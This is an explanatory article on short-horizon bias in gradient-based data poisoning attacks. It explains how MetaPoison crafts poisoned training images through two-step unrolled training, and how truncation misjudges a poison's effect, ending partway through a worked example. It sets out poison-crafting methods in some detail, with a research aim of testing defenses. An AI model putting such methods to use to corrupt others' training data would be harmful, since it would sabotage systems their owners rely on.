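# Short-horizon bias in data poisoning attacks optimized through truncated training

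## How does an attacker optimize poisoned training data?

In data poisoning, an attacker targets a machine learning model through its training data, without touching the model itself. The attacker alters or adds some training examples (the poisons), which someone else then trains on. One family of attacks optimizes the poisons by repeatedly simulating the training run, checking how well the attack worked, and adjusting the poisons to make it work better. Real training runs are usually too long to simulate exactly each time, so some attacks simulate only a few training steps. This saves a huge amount of computing, but the poisons that look best after a few steps may not work best at the end of training. This systematic error is called short-horizon bias, and it matters mostly because researchers use these attacks to test defenses.

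The attacker in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) wants an image classifier to label one particular photograph of a parrot as a dog, without editing that photograph. Huang and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They altered 500 of the dog pictures, changing each color value by at most 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255) in addition to a slight shift of the colors. They left the labels unchanged, since the pictures still showed dogs. They then trained 60 networks from random starting weights, six for each of ten target birds. Most of the networks labeled their target bird a dog, and accuracy on other images hardly changed.

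Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an attacker can get such pictures into a training set simply by putting them on the web and waiting for data-harvesting bots to collect them.

The parrot attack is a targeted one, in the terms of Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*: the attacker wants specific test examples misclassified and everything else left normal. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy overall. For instance, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, nearly doubled the error of a simple handwritten-digit classifier with less than 6% poison. Researchers score targeted attacks by how often they succeed and indiscriminate ones by how far accuracy falls. (Backdoor attacks are a separate category, because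 there the attacker must also place a trigger pattern in the input at test time.)

### One optimization inside another

Let $p$ stand for the poisons, written as one long list of numbers. For 500 CIFAR-10 pictures that is about 1.5 million color values. Let $w$ stand for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two losses matter. The training loss $L_{\text{train}}(w,p)$ measures how badly a network with weights $w$ fits the training set, clean examples and poisons together. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}(w)$ measures how far that network is from doing what the attacker wants, such as calling the parrot a dog. The attacker's problem is then

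$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(w^*(p)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad w^*(p)=\arg\min_{w}\,L_{\text{train}}(w,p).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of poisons the attacker allows, such as edits too small to notice. The attacker searches this set for poisons that cause a network fit as well as possible to the training data to make the attacker's chosen mistake. This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating the outer objective requires solving the inner problem. An indiscriminate attacker solves the same problem but sets $L_{\text{adv}}$ to minus the average loss on clean held-out examples.

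Optimizing the poisons $p$ is hard because they affect the attacker's objective $L_{\text{adv}}$ only through the weights that training produces. The attacker therefore has to know how those weights would shift if a pixel changed.

For simple models, an attacker can calculate how the trained weights change with $p$ from the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at its exact minimum. Differentiating that condition shows how the minimum moves with $p$. Early attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression used this method. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that it fails for deep networks because it requires solving a linear system as large as the number of weights and assumes that training has converged accurately, which is rare in deep learning. Attackers of deep networks therefore replace the ideal $w^*(p)$ with the weights that an actual training run produces.

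### Differentiating through training

Training by gradient descent starts from initial weights $w_0$ and repeats one small update $T$ times:

$$w_t = w_{t-1}-\alpha\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w_{t-1},p),\qquad t=1,\dots,T.$$

The gradient $\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}$ measures how fast the training loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses the loss on a small batch of examples, so a poison directly affects only the steps whose batch contains it.

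Unrolling means writing these $T$ updates out as one long computation from $p$ to $w_T$. The chain rule then applies to it as it would to any other computation. Two matrices describe what happens at step $t$:

$$A_t=\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial w_{t-1}}=I-\alpha\,\nabla_w^2L_{\text{train}}(w_{t-1},p),\qquad B_t=\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial p}=-\alpha\,\nabla_p\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w_{t-1},p).$$

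$B_t$ describes how the weights after step $t$ respond directly to a change in the poisons, with the weights before the step held fixed. $A_t$ describes what step $t$ does to a change already present in the weights. The identity matrix $I$ alone would leave that change as it was. The correction to $I$ contains the Hessian $\nabla_w^2L_{\text{train}}$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction of weight space.

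Write $g_T=\nabla_wL_{\text{adv}}(w_T)$, as a row, for the gradient of the adversarial loss at the end of training. The gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisons, or hypergradient, is

$$\frac{d\,L_{\text{adv}}(w_T)}{dp}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_T\,A_TA_{T-1}\cdots A_{t+1}\,B_t .$$

Each term follows one push. Reading from the right, the poisons nudge the weights at step $t$, the remaining $T-t$ steps of training carry the nudge forward, and $g_T$ converts whatever is left of it into a change in the adversarial loss. With three training steps the whole sum is

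$$g_3B_3+g_3A_3B_2+g_3A_3A_2B_1 .$$

The poison's effect at the last training step changes the final weights directly. Its effect at the first step passes through every later step, which may shrink it, preserve it or change its direction. Much of the argument about short horizons depends on how those products of $A$ matrices transform the early effects.

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive the formula for tuning the settings of a training run. It also applies to poisoning because poisons are, mathematically, settings too. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, had already used such gradients to create ten training images of digits, starting from blank images and adjusting the pixels so that a network would learn better from them. A poisoner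 optimizes training data in the same way, but for a different objective.

After computing the hypergradient, the attacker moves $p$ a small step against it, brings $p$ back into $\mathcal{P}$ if the edits have become too large, and repeats. This outer loop is called crafting. The attacker usually doesn't have the victim model, which somebody else will train on the poisons, and doesn't know its starting weights. So crafting uses a surrogate model that the attacker trains as a stand-in.

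### What the full sum costs

The efficient way to compute the sum is to work backwards from step $T$. Multiplying the row $g_T$ by $B_T$ gives the last term, and multiplying $g_T$ by $A_T$ gives the row for the previous step. The same two multiplications repeat down to step 1, so the program carries only one row vector at a time. But $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on $w_{t-1}$, so the program needs every earlier set of weights, in reverse order, after training has replaced them.

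Storing the weights after every update takes a lot of space. Maclaurin and colleagues consider a hypothetical network whose weights take about 1 gigabyte and receive tens of thousands of updates, which would require tens of terabytes. Running standard differentiation software on the entire training run would require even more, because it saves the intermediate results of every operation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that this would take terabytes even for a toy problem like MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits.

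*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tabulates the main ways to trade memory against time or exactness. In the table below, $M$ is the number of weights, $N$ is the number of values in $p$, and $c$ is the time one training step takes. The last column gives the calculated storage for a run of 80,000 steps.

| Method | Extra time | Extra memory | Sets of weights held, $T=80{,}000$ | Exact? |
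|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backward pass | $O(cT)$ | $O(MT)$ | 80,000 | Yes |
| Checkpointing every $\sqrt{T}$ steps | $O(cT)$, roughly doubled | $O(M\sqrt{T})$ | a few hundred | Yes |
| Backward pass through the last $K$ steps | $O(cK)$ | $O(MK)$ | $K$ | No |
| Forward pass | $O(cNT)$ | $O(MN)$ | none, but an $M\times N$ matrix | Yes |

Checkpointing saves the weights only at intervals and recomputes the steps in between when the backward pass reaches them. The forward pass needs no stored history because it updates the derivative of the weights alongside training, but it is $N$ times slower, which is acceptable for tuning two or three settings but impractical for 1.5 million color values. With a truncated backward pass, the attacker still trains for all $T$ steps but keeps only the last $K$ terms of the sum. MetaPoison saves more computation by starting from a partly trained network,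 training it for $K$ steps and scoring the attack after those steps.

Both $A_t$ and $B_t$ contain second derivatives. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a small digit-recognition network with more than 450,000 weights, and its Hessian would have some 200 billion entries. Attackers don't compute the full matrix, because the backward pass only needs a vector times the matrix. Maclaurin and colleagues get this product by differentiating the dot product of the gradient with the vector. This requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which Engstrom and colleagues put at two to three times the operations of an ordinary one, and the specialized software that speeds up normal training doesn't exist for it yet.

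All of this computation produces a single hypergradient, and crafting poisons requires many. MetaPoison updates its poisons 60 times, averaging over 24 surrogate networks at each update. If each network were fully trained every time, one set of poisons would take 1,440 training runs.

This is why Huang and colleagues unroll only two steps of training ($K=2$). They compare this with 60 to 200 steps in earlier work on deep networks by Muñoz-González and colleagues, and with about 100,000 steps for unrolling all of training in their own setting. The exact count is 80,000, since their victim models train on 50,000 images in batches of 125 for 200 passes, so two steps are 1/40,000 of the full training run.

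The middle figure, however, comes from very small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues report 200 steps for a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons and 60 to 100 for linear models, but they give no number for their one deep network. The comparison therefore has no real midpoint for deep learning between two steps and the full training run. Huang and colleagues also had reasons besides compute for choosing a short unroll. They cite a proof by Shaban and colleagues that truncation error shrinks exponentially in $K$ under certain conditions, and they expect long unrolls to overfit to a particular surrogate.

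### Why weak attacks flatter defenses

When a poisoning attack fails against a defense, there may be no effective poisons, or the attacker's optimizer may have failed to find them. The measured success rate can't distinguish these cases, because it is only a lower bound on what the best possible attack would achieve. A successful attack therefore proves that the defense can be broken, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the defense works.

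Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five filters that remove odd-looking examples before training. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters. They then built adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, by adding the filters to the bilevel problem as constraints. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24%. They warn that defenses tested only on basic attacks "might give a false sense of security".

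When Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 training digits, a logistic regression classifier's error rose from 2% to 4.3%, while their deep network's error barely rose. They concluded from this preliminary experiment that deep networks "seem to be more resilient". But three years later, MetaPoison succeeded 40 to 90% of the time against several deep architectures by poisoning 1% of the training data. The two results are only loosely comparable because the earlier attack was indiscriminate and the later one was targeted. MetaPoison also succeeded with a short horizon of $K=2$, which is evidence against a simple link between longer horizons and stronger attacks.

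In a later indiscriminate attack, Engstrom and colleagues computed the full hypergradient with a more efficient form of checkpointing. They cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by replacing 2.5% of its training images. The strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when its poisons had to be valid images. Part of the gain came from altering the training procedure to make it easier to differentiate, but the same poisons still cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under an ordinary procedure. The earlier attack had thus greatly understated how vulnerable standard training is. However, that attack first looked for a bad model and then for poisons that would lead training to it, rather than using a truncated hypergradient. The comparison therefore shows that a better optimizer can make an attack much stronger, but it doesn't show how much of the difference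 a longer horizon would make.

A defense can look good because the attack was poorly optimized, but also because of the poisoning rate or the targets chosen for the test. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, finds that they often pick arbitrary and typically low poisoning rates, which biases results toward the defense. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, reports an average attack success rate of 78.94% across 900 target-and-label combinations on CIFAR-10 airplanes with 1% poison. About 59% of the combinations succeeded in every trial, while about 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

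Readers can see those choices in the experimental setup, but a short horizon is easier to miss, because the attack can work well on an undefended model and still be far from the best attack on a defended one. Some defenses stop training early, and others fine-tune the model on clean data afterwards. Both change how many training steps lie between the poisons and the finished model, and a two-step look-ahead doesn't simulate those steps.

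## What does MetaPoison compute with two training steps?

MetaPoison never trains a network to completion while crafting. The attacker keeps 24 partly trained surrogates, each at a different epoch (one pass through the training set, or 400 steps here), and repeatedly checks how the current poisons would affect each of them over the next two steps. With the default settings that Huang and colleagues use, the algorithm goes like this:

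1. Train 24 surrogates from random weights on clean data, one of them for one epoch, the next for two, and so on up to 24.
2. Choose the images to poison, such as 500 dogs.
3. Copy each surrogate's weights and train the copy for $K=2$ steps on the poisoned training set.
4. Record each copy's adversarial loss on the target image. The copy has then done its job.
5. Train each original surrogate for one more epoch on the clean training set. If it has passed the last epoch of the range, restart it from new random weights.
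6. Average the 24 adversarial losses and differentiate the average with respect to the poisons, back through the two steps.
7. Update the poisons and clip any edit that exceeds the limit.
8. Go back to step 3, until the poisons have had 60 updates.

The stagger in step 1 implies a range of 24 epochs, so each surrogate restarts two or three times during crafting.

The update in step 7 uses Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales the step for each value separately. Its step size starts at 200, although an edit may change a color value by at most 8 (leaving aside the color shift). Adam's first step moves every value by roughly the full step size, so the first update pushes nearly every edit to its positive or negative limit. Early in crafting, the signs of the hypergradient's entries therefore matter much more than their sizes. A short horizon would do little harm if it only shrank the whole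 hypergradient evenly, but it could give entries the wrong sign.

### One exposure at a time

The algorithm as listed takes each training step on the whole dataset. According to a footnote, this is for brevity, and the real steps use small batches, repeated until every image has been used once. Huang and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail in an earlier version of the paper. Each time a surrogate reaches a batch containing poisons during an epoch, the attacker unrolls two steps from the surrogate's current weights and stores the gradient for the poisons in that batch. The attacker updates the poisons only at the end of the epoch, once all of them have a gradient.

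When 500 of the 50,000 images are poisons, a batch of 125 images contains 1.25 poisons on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none. So the hypergradient for one dog picture measures roughly how a single exposure to that picture affects the target's label two steps later, whereas the victim model trains on the same picture 200 times.

Huang and colleagues call the batched and full-dataset versions effectively equivalent. That seems about right if the effects of the poisons are additive, because Adam cancels the difference in scale. The equivalence is less clear when poisons in different batches interact, since most of those interactions fall outside a two-step window.

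For the batched version, Huang and colleagues estimate 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison: 2 unrolled steps, times 2 for differentiating through them, times 60 updates, times 24 surrogates. They compare this with 12,000 passes for an older attack that makes poisons resemble the target in the network's internal features. The purpose of unrolling only two steps is to keep the count independent of how long the victim trains.

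The MetaPoison paper acknowledges that this count leaves out the training of the surrogates. Advancing 24 surrogates by one epoch at each of 60 updates takes 1,440 epochs, or about seven full victim runs. The look-aheads for all 500 poisons add roughly 1.6 million passes, or about 20 more runs, after allowing for poisons that share a batch. The total is still about a fiftieth of the 1,440 complete training runs that crafting would take without the shortcut. In practice, crafting 500 poisons takes about 6 GPU-hours.

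### The objective it minimizes

Write $U_n(w,p)$ for the weights after $n$ training steps on the poisoned training set, starting from weights $w$. Let $p_0$ stand for the original, unedited pictures. A victim that starts from $w_0$ and trains for $T$ steps ends at $U_T(w_0,p)$, so the attacker would like to minimize

$$F(p)=\mathbb{E}\;L_{\text{adv}}\big(U_T(w_0,p)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random starting weights and batch orders. MetaPoison instead minimizes

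$$F_K(p)=\mathbb{E}\;L_{\text{adv}}\big(U_K(U_s(w_0,p_0),\,p)\big),$$

where the average also runs over $s$, the number of clean training steps before the look-ahead begins. In words, this is the average adversarial loss two steps after each checkpoint. The 24 surrogates provide a fresh sample of checkpoints at every update.

The poisons $p$ are present in all 80,000 training steps of $F$, but only in the last two steps of $F_K$, which follow clean training.

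With two training steps, MetaPoison scores the attack at intermediate weights, and this score can be far from the final result. Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set with altered frog images to get a particular airplane classified as a frog. Their adversarial loss falls below zero when the attack succeeds. Over the first 25 updates to the poisons, the average two-step loss fell from about 9 to about 4, then leveled off and never reached zero, so the attack fails by this measure. But when they trained 20 victims from scratch on poisons saved at various points, the victims' adversarial loss kept improving for up to 200 updates.

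Their explanation is that each exposure shifts the network slightly, and these shifts add up over training. In this experiment, minimizing the two-step loss did produce poisons that worked on fully trained networks. However, the two-step loss was nearly flat over a long stretch in which the real objective was still improving, though it may have been falling by amounts too small to show on the curve. Either way, an attacker can't tell from the two-step loss how good the poisons are or when to stop.

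The shortcut also drops each poison's influence on later training. Take a poison that the network trains on at step $t$. In the full hypergradient from the previous section, this exposure contributes

$$g_T\,A_T\cdots A_{t+2}\;A_{t+1}B_t .$$

MetaPoison trains on steps $t$ and $t+1$ and then scores the attack, so the same exposure contributes

$$g_{t+1}\;A_{t+1}B_t .$$

The two expressions differ only in the row on the left. The row $g_TA_T\cdots A_{t+2}$ measures how a small change to the weights just after step $t+1$ would alter the adversarial loss at the end of training, while $g_{t+1}$ measures how it would alter that loss immediately. MetaPoison uses the immediate effect instead of the eventual one. For an exposure at step 10,000, this omits a product of about 70,000 matrices.

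This substitution is harmless if changes that help the attacker in the short term also help in about the same proportions at the end of training, but not if later training preserves some changes and erases others.

### The surrogates train on clean data

The remaining difference is where the look-ahead starts. In the algorithm, the copies train on the poisoned set, but the surrogates they are copied from train on the original set. The paper's text also describes the surrogates as "vanilla-trained" between updates. In a footnote to their first submission, Huang and colleagues say they tried including the poisons in the surrogates' training too, but clean training worked better in practice.

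The released code is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. *meta.py*, which builds the look-ahead, leaves poisons out of every batch by default, and a separate script has to enable them.

So the weights from which MetaPoison looks ahead never reflect the effect of earlier poisoning. Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks at each of three poisoning levels and tracked the adversarial loss on one target bird. The loss started at about the same level in all the networks. By the end of training it had risen to around 12 in the clean networks and fallen to around −6 in those with 5% poison, while with 0.5% poison it hovered near zero. A clean surrogate therefore classifies the bird correctly with growing confidence during the same period in which a heavily poisoned victim is learning to classify it as a dog.

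The poisons probably also affect the victim's weights differently from the surrogate's. A training image changes the weights less once the network fits it well. By epoch 20, the victim has trained on each poison 20 times, whereas the surrogate has trained only on the unedited image. MetaPoison may therefore overestimate how much the poisons change the victim's weights late in training.

The footnote doesn't explain why clean training worked better, and it gives no numbers. One possible reason is that the poisons change after every epoch, so a surrogate trained on them would have learned from a series of outdated poisons, and the victim doesn't train on those either. Huang and colleagues also report that training the network weights and the poisons jointly made the poisons overfit to the last epochs and lose their effect on new networks. A surrogate trained from scratch on the current poisons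 would match the victim more closely, but it would take much more compute, and the footnote doesn't include it in the comparison.

The code differs from the published formula in two other ways. Number the look-ahead steps 1 and 2. The paper scores the attack after step 2 and differentiates through the poisons in both steps, which gives $g_2B_2+g_2A_2B_1$. In *meta.py*, the objective averages the adversarial loss after each step. The same poisons are present in both batches, but the code blocks the gradient through the images in the second one. The result is

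$$\tfrac12\big(g_1B_1+g_2A_2B_1\big).$$

This credits a poison only for its first exposure, and half of the credit comes from a one-step horizon. The change is small, but if anything it makes the look-ahead more short-sighted than the paper suggests.

### Two ways to truncate

People use "truncation" for two different shortcuts. MetaPoison uses look-ahead truncation, which scores the attack $K$ steps after a checkpoint. Shaban and colleagues study backward truncation, which trains fully but differentiates through only the last $K$ steps. MetaPoison cites a theorem to support a small $K$, but that theorem is about backward truncation.

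The table compares them using an example with four training steps and $K=2$. In this example, the checkpoints for look-ahead truncation are before steps 1, 2 and 3.

| | Full unrolling | Backward truncation | Look-ahead truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before the score | $T$ poisoned steps | $T$ poisoned steps | $s$ clean steps, then $K$ poisoned steps |
| Weights scored | Final | Final | Those at step $s+K$ |
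| Steps differentiated | All $T$ | The last $K$ | The $K$ steps after each checkpoint |
| Hypergradient in the example | $g_4B_4+g_4A_4B_3$ $+\,g_4A_4A_3B_2$ $+\,g_4A_4A_3A_2B_1$ | $g_4B_4+g_4A_4B_3$ | $(g_2B_2+g_2A_2B_1)$ $+\,(g_3B_3+g_3A_3B_2)$ $+\,(g_4B_4+g_4A_4B_3)$, divided by 3 |

Backward truncation keeps the right objective but computes only part of its gradient. Look-ahead truncation, at least as published, computes the complete gradient of a different objective. It includes exposures from many stages of training, but it cuts each one's influence short. (The symbols in the last column also have different values, because MetaPoison computes them along mostly clean training runs.)

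With backward truncation, each update requires a full training run, which also gives the attacker the true adversarial loss. The attacker can then see whether an update made the poisons worse and, if so, undo it. With look-ahead truncation, the attacker has to train separate victim models to find out, as Huang and colleagues did with the frogs.

It also means that $K=2$ is a different amount of truncation in the two methods. In MetaPoison's setting, the last two batches of a training run would contain two or three poisons on average. Backward truncation with $K=2$ would give the other 497 or so no gradient. Covering every poison once would take around 400 steps. The last steps also have a learning rate 100 times smaller than at the start, since Huang and colleagues reduce it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Backward truncation with such a short window would be close to useless here, whereas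 looking two steps ahead from many checkpoints gives every poison a usable gradient at each update.

### What averaging over epochs can and can't fix

Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single network overfit to its weights at that epoch and then fail to steer newly initialized networks. Averaging over 24 staggered surrogates solves this by favoring poisons that push toward the attacker's label from many starting points. It also helps the poisons transfer to victims the attacker knows little about. The averaged hypergradient includes exposures from early and late epochs, so a poison can't score well by working at only one stage.

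Huang and colleagues write that this makes poisons effective at any stage of training, but the default surrogates cover only the first 24 of the victim's 200 epochs. Even if no surrogate restarted, 60 updates would take the oldest one only to epoch 84. The learning rate first drops at epoch 100, so crafting never simulates the smaller steps in the second half of the victim's training. This gap may not matter much, because the networks they tracked fit the training set almost perfectly by about epoch 50. Adding later checkpoints would also close it easily.

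Starting the look-ahead from a later checkpoint wouldn't lengthen the horizon, because it would still end after two steps. Using more surrogates only gives a more precise estimate of the same two-step average.

A made-up example shows how this can favor the wrong poison. Suppose each exposure to poison A lowers the adversarial loss by 1.0 after two steps, while each exposure to poison B lowers it by 0.3. By the next exposure, an epoch later, the network has lost 95% of A's effect but only 10% of B's. MetaPoison ranks A above B at every checkpoint, and therefore on average. Over a long training run, however, A's total effect levels off at $1.0/0.95\approx1.05$, while B's builds up to $0.3/0.1=3$.

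One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues found the experiments convincing but wasn't persuaded that the algorithm is a good way to approximate the bilevel problem. The reviewer thought MetaPoison succeeds because random restarts and a short inner loop produce poisons that generalize better than a full solution would. If the reviewer is right, the attack's success could have little to do with how accurately it predicts the end of training.

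## How does a short horizon misjudge a poison's effect?

The term short-horizon bias comes from research on learning rates. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied algorithms that tune a network's learning rate automatically. Such an algorithm unrolls some training steps, measures the loss at the end and adjusts the learning rate to reduce it. Tuning can take thousands of adjustments, and a full training run for each would take too long, so the algorithm uses the loss after perhaps 100 steps. Wu and colleagues found that learning rates chosen this way work badly in the much longer runs they are meant for.

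A poisoner takes the same risk when choosing a poison, because they judge it by its effect after $K$ steps even though its effect after $T$ steps is what matters.

### Why short-sighted learning rates fail

Wu and colleagues explain the failure with a noisy quadratic model. Each weight $\theta_i$ has its own parabola-shaped valley with curvature $h_i$. A small batch of examples gives only a rough picture of the whole dataset, so each training step uses a copy of the valley whose minimum $c_i$ is slightly off:

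$$\hat L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i(\theta_i-c_i)^2,\qquad c_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_i^2).$$

The true minimum is at zero. Take a single weight and let $A$ be its average squared distance from that minimum. One step of plain gradient descent changes $A$ to

$$A'=(1-\alpha h)^2A+\alpha^2h^2\sigma^2.$$

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the noise that the step lets in. The greedy learning rate, which makes $A'$ as small as possible after one step, is

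$$\alpha=\frac{A}{h\,(A+\sigma^2)}.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, the greedy learning rate is $0.99/h$ when $A=100$ and $0.09/h$ when $A=0.1$, so the steps are large far from the minimum and small near it. Each step changes $A$ to $A'=A\sigma^2/(A+\sigma^2)$, which is smaller when $A$ is smaller. A lower error now therefore never causes a higher error later, so the best next step is also best for the end of training. The same holds in the spherical case, where every direction has the same curvature and noise, because one learning rate suits them all.

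Greedy choices are also optimal when there is no noise, even if the curvatures differ widely, provided that both the learning rate and the momentum are chosen at each step. Momentum carries part of the previous step into the next one. The greedy choices reproduce conjugate gradient, a classical algorithm that at every step reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method could reach.

The bias arises when training is noisy and the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, as in most neural network training. Lowering the learning rate reduces the fluctuations in the high-curvature directions, so the loss drops at once. But the weights are still far from their optimum in the low-curvature directions, and they now move toward it very slowly. The loss after a short horizon reflects the immediate drop but not most of the lost progress.

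Wu and colleagues measured this in a model with 1,000 weights trained for 250 steps. The greedy schedule ended with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed settings. A schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 ended at 4.25. This long-horizon schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the sharpest directions hardly fell, and then lowered the rate.

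They saw the same pattern in neural networks. On MNIST, they fitted a schedule that lowers the learning rate over time, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. The exponent that controls how fast the rate falls differed more than a hundredfold between the shortest and longest horizons. After 20,000 steps of training, the 100-step schedule had a training loss over 1,000 times higher than the 20,000-step one, though the gap in error rates was less drastic. In another experiment, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, an algorithm that looked 5 steps ahead adjusted the learning rate during training. It soon cut the rate to a very small value, whatever the starting point, and progress slowed.

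When all five look-ahead steps used the same batch, the learning rates instead grew so large that training became unstable. So the direction in which a short horizon biases the choice depends on what the look-ahead leaves out.

A weak optimizer can also hide the bias. Grosse, one of Wu's coauthors, says in the lecture *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization* (2022) that papers sometimes report success with short-horizon tuning only because they didn't optimize the short-horizon objective well enough. MetaPoison stops after 60 updates, but its success doesn't seem to depend on stopping early. In the frog experiment, victims' adversarial loss kept improving for up to 200 updates.

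The learning-rate problem persists. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write that training for learned optimizers (small networks that compute weight updates for larger ones) remains biased toward short unrolls. One cause is that each simulated run restarts from random weights, so the optimizer gets much more practice on early steps than on late ones, where failures are more common.

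None of this matters if the real horizon is short. Wu and colleagues give the example of few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples. *Dataset Distillation* (2018) describes a poisoning case, in which synthetic images make a well-trained classifier forget one category after a single gradient step but leave it accurate on the others. The attacker controls and needs only that one update, so a one-step horizon is exact.

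### What carries over to poisons

The noise half of the argument applies mainly to learning rates. Lowering a learning rate looks so good in the short run because it shrinks the random fluctuations in every direction. Slightly editing 500 dog pictures doesn't shrink them, so there is no reason to expect poisoning to produce anything like the collapse in learning rates. The size of those learning-rate errors is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in MetaPoison.

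The part of short-horizon bias that involves low-curvature directions does apply to poisoning. Training moves slowly along these directions, so a poison's effect there contributes almost nothing to a score taken a few steps later. Grosse treats this as a separate problem from the learning-rate one, and it can occur without noise.

This is consistent with the result that greedy choices are optimal without noise, because that result covers a different problem. There, the algorithm chooses new settings at every step to reduce the training loss. A poisoner has to choose one set of poisons for the whole run, and has a goal other than reducing that loss.

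Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, work out what happens to the hypergradient. In a quadratic model, the exact calculation of how the trained weights respond to the data divides by the curvature, using the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$. Differentiating through $K$ steps replaces that inverse with a sum of $K$ terms:

$$\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H)^j\;\approx\;\Big(H+\tfrac{1}{\alpha K}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

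The right-hand side divides by the curvature plus $1/(\alpha K)$. The added term hardly matters in directions where the curvature is much larger than $1/(\alpha K)$, but where the curvature is much smaller, the term dominates the sum and the hypergradient loses most of the response in that direction. Vicol and colleagues conclude that $K$-step unrolling mainly captures how the weights respond in high-curvature directions.

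Their framework covers dataset distillation, which is mathematically close to poisoning because it optimizes a small synthetic training set. Grosse gives a simple example in which 13 training points are adjusted so that a curve fitted to them matches one given point. Only the middle training point matters for this, and the exact hypergradient moves only that one. The truncated hypergradient instead makes smooth, low-frequency adjustments, because it doesn't account for the curve's ability to learn a sharp spike with enough training. Grosse warns that data optimized this way may not work as well if someone trains on it for more steps.

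Researchers who distill datasets treat this as a practical problem. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022) calls it truncation bias. In *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* (2023), Feng, Vedantam and Kempe designed their truncation to still cover long dependencies.

Vicol and colleagues also demonstrate a failure that is easy to confuse with a short horizon. They alternately updated a linear digit classifier and a single synthetic image, and the classifier reached 90.8% accuracy on the original digits. A new classifier trained on the finished image reached only 12.9%. The first classifier had learned from every version of the image. MetaPoison avoids this problem by training its surrogates on clean data and restarting them, but this doesn't lengthen its horizon.

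### A worked example with two weights

The numbers in this example are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A network has two weights. The training loss has curvature 1 in the direction of the first weight (the fast direction) and 0.01 in the direction of the second (the slow direction). The learning rate is 0.1, and both weights start at the minimum of the clean training loss.

Now a poison shifts that minimum by $s$ in one of the directions. Each training step covers a fraction $0.1h$ of the remaining distance, so after $n$ steps the weight has moved by

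$$s\,\big[1-(1-0.1h)^n\big].$$

The table gives the fraction of the shift that each weight has completed. The last column is for a poison discussed below.

| Training steps | Fast direction | Slow direction | Fast ÷ slow | Gain from shifting +1 fast, −3 slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 95 | +0.18 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.010 | 65 | +0.62 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 10.5 | +0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.6 | −0.90 |
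| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | −2.00 |

Each step adds a tenth of the shift in the fast direction and a thousandth in the slow direction, and erases the same fraction of what earlier steps added in that direction. Both totals end up at $s$. A two-step score includes the first two additions but not the long accumulation that follows.

(Look-ahead truncation and backward truncation give the same hypergradient here, provided that the attacker's objective is linear, because the curvature never changes.)

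Suppose the adversarial loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in either weight. The attacker's gain is this fall in loss. A short horizon misjudges a poison's effect in three ways.

The short horizon gets the size of the effect wrong. A poison that shifts both minima by 1 has a gain of 0.19 after two steps and 2 at the end, so the two-step score is less than a tenth of the true effect. If all directions had the same curvature, this would be the only error, and it would be fairly harmless because every poison's score would shrink by the same factor, leaving the ranking unchanged. Such an underestimate may partly explain why the two-step loss for MetaPoison's frogs never reached the level of a successful attack.

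A short horizon also misjudges which direction to shift in. The two-step score gives a shift in the fast direction about 95 times as much weight as an equal shift in the slow direction, although both add the same amount to the gain after full training. Suppose the attacker's budget requires the squares of the two shifts to add up to 1. The two-step gain is then largest with a shift of 0.99994 in the fast direction and 0.0105 in the slow one, which achieves a gain of about 1.01 after full training. Splitting the budget evenly, with a shift of 0.71 in each direction, achieves 1.41. This final gain is 40% larger, even though the even split's two-step score is 29% lower.

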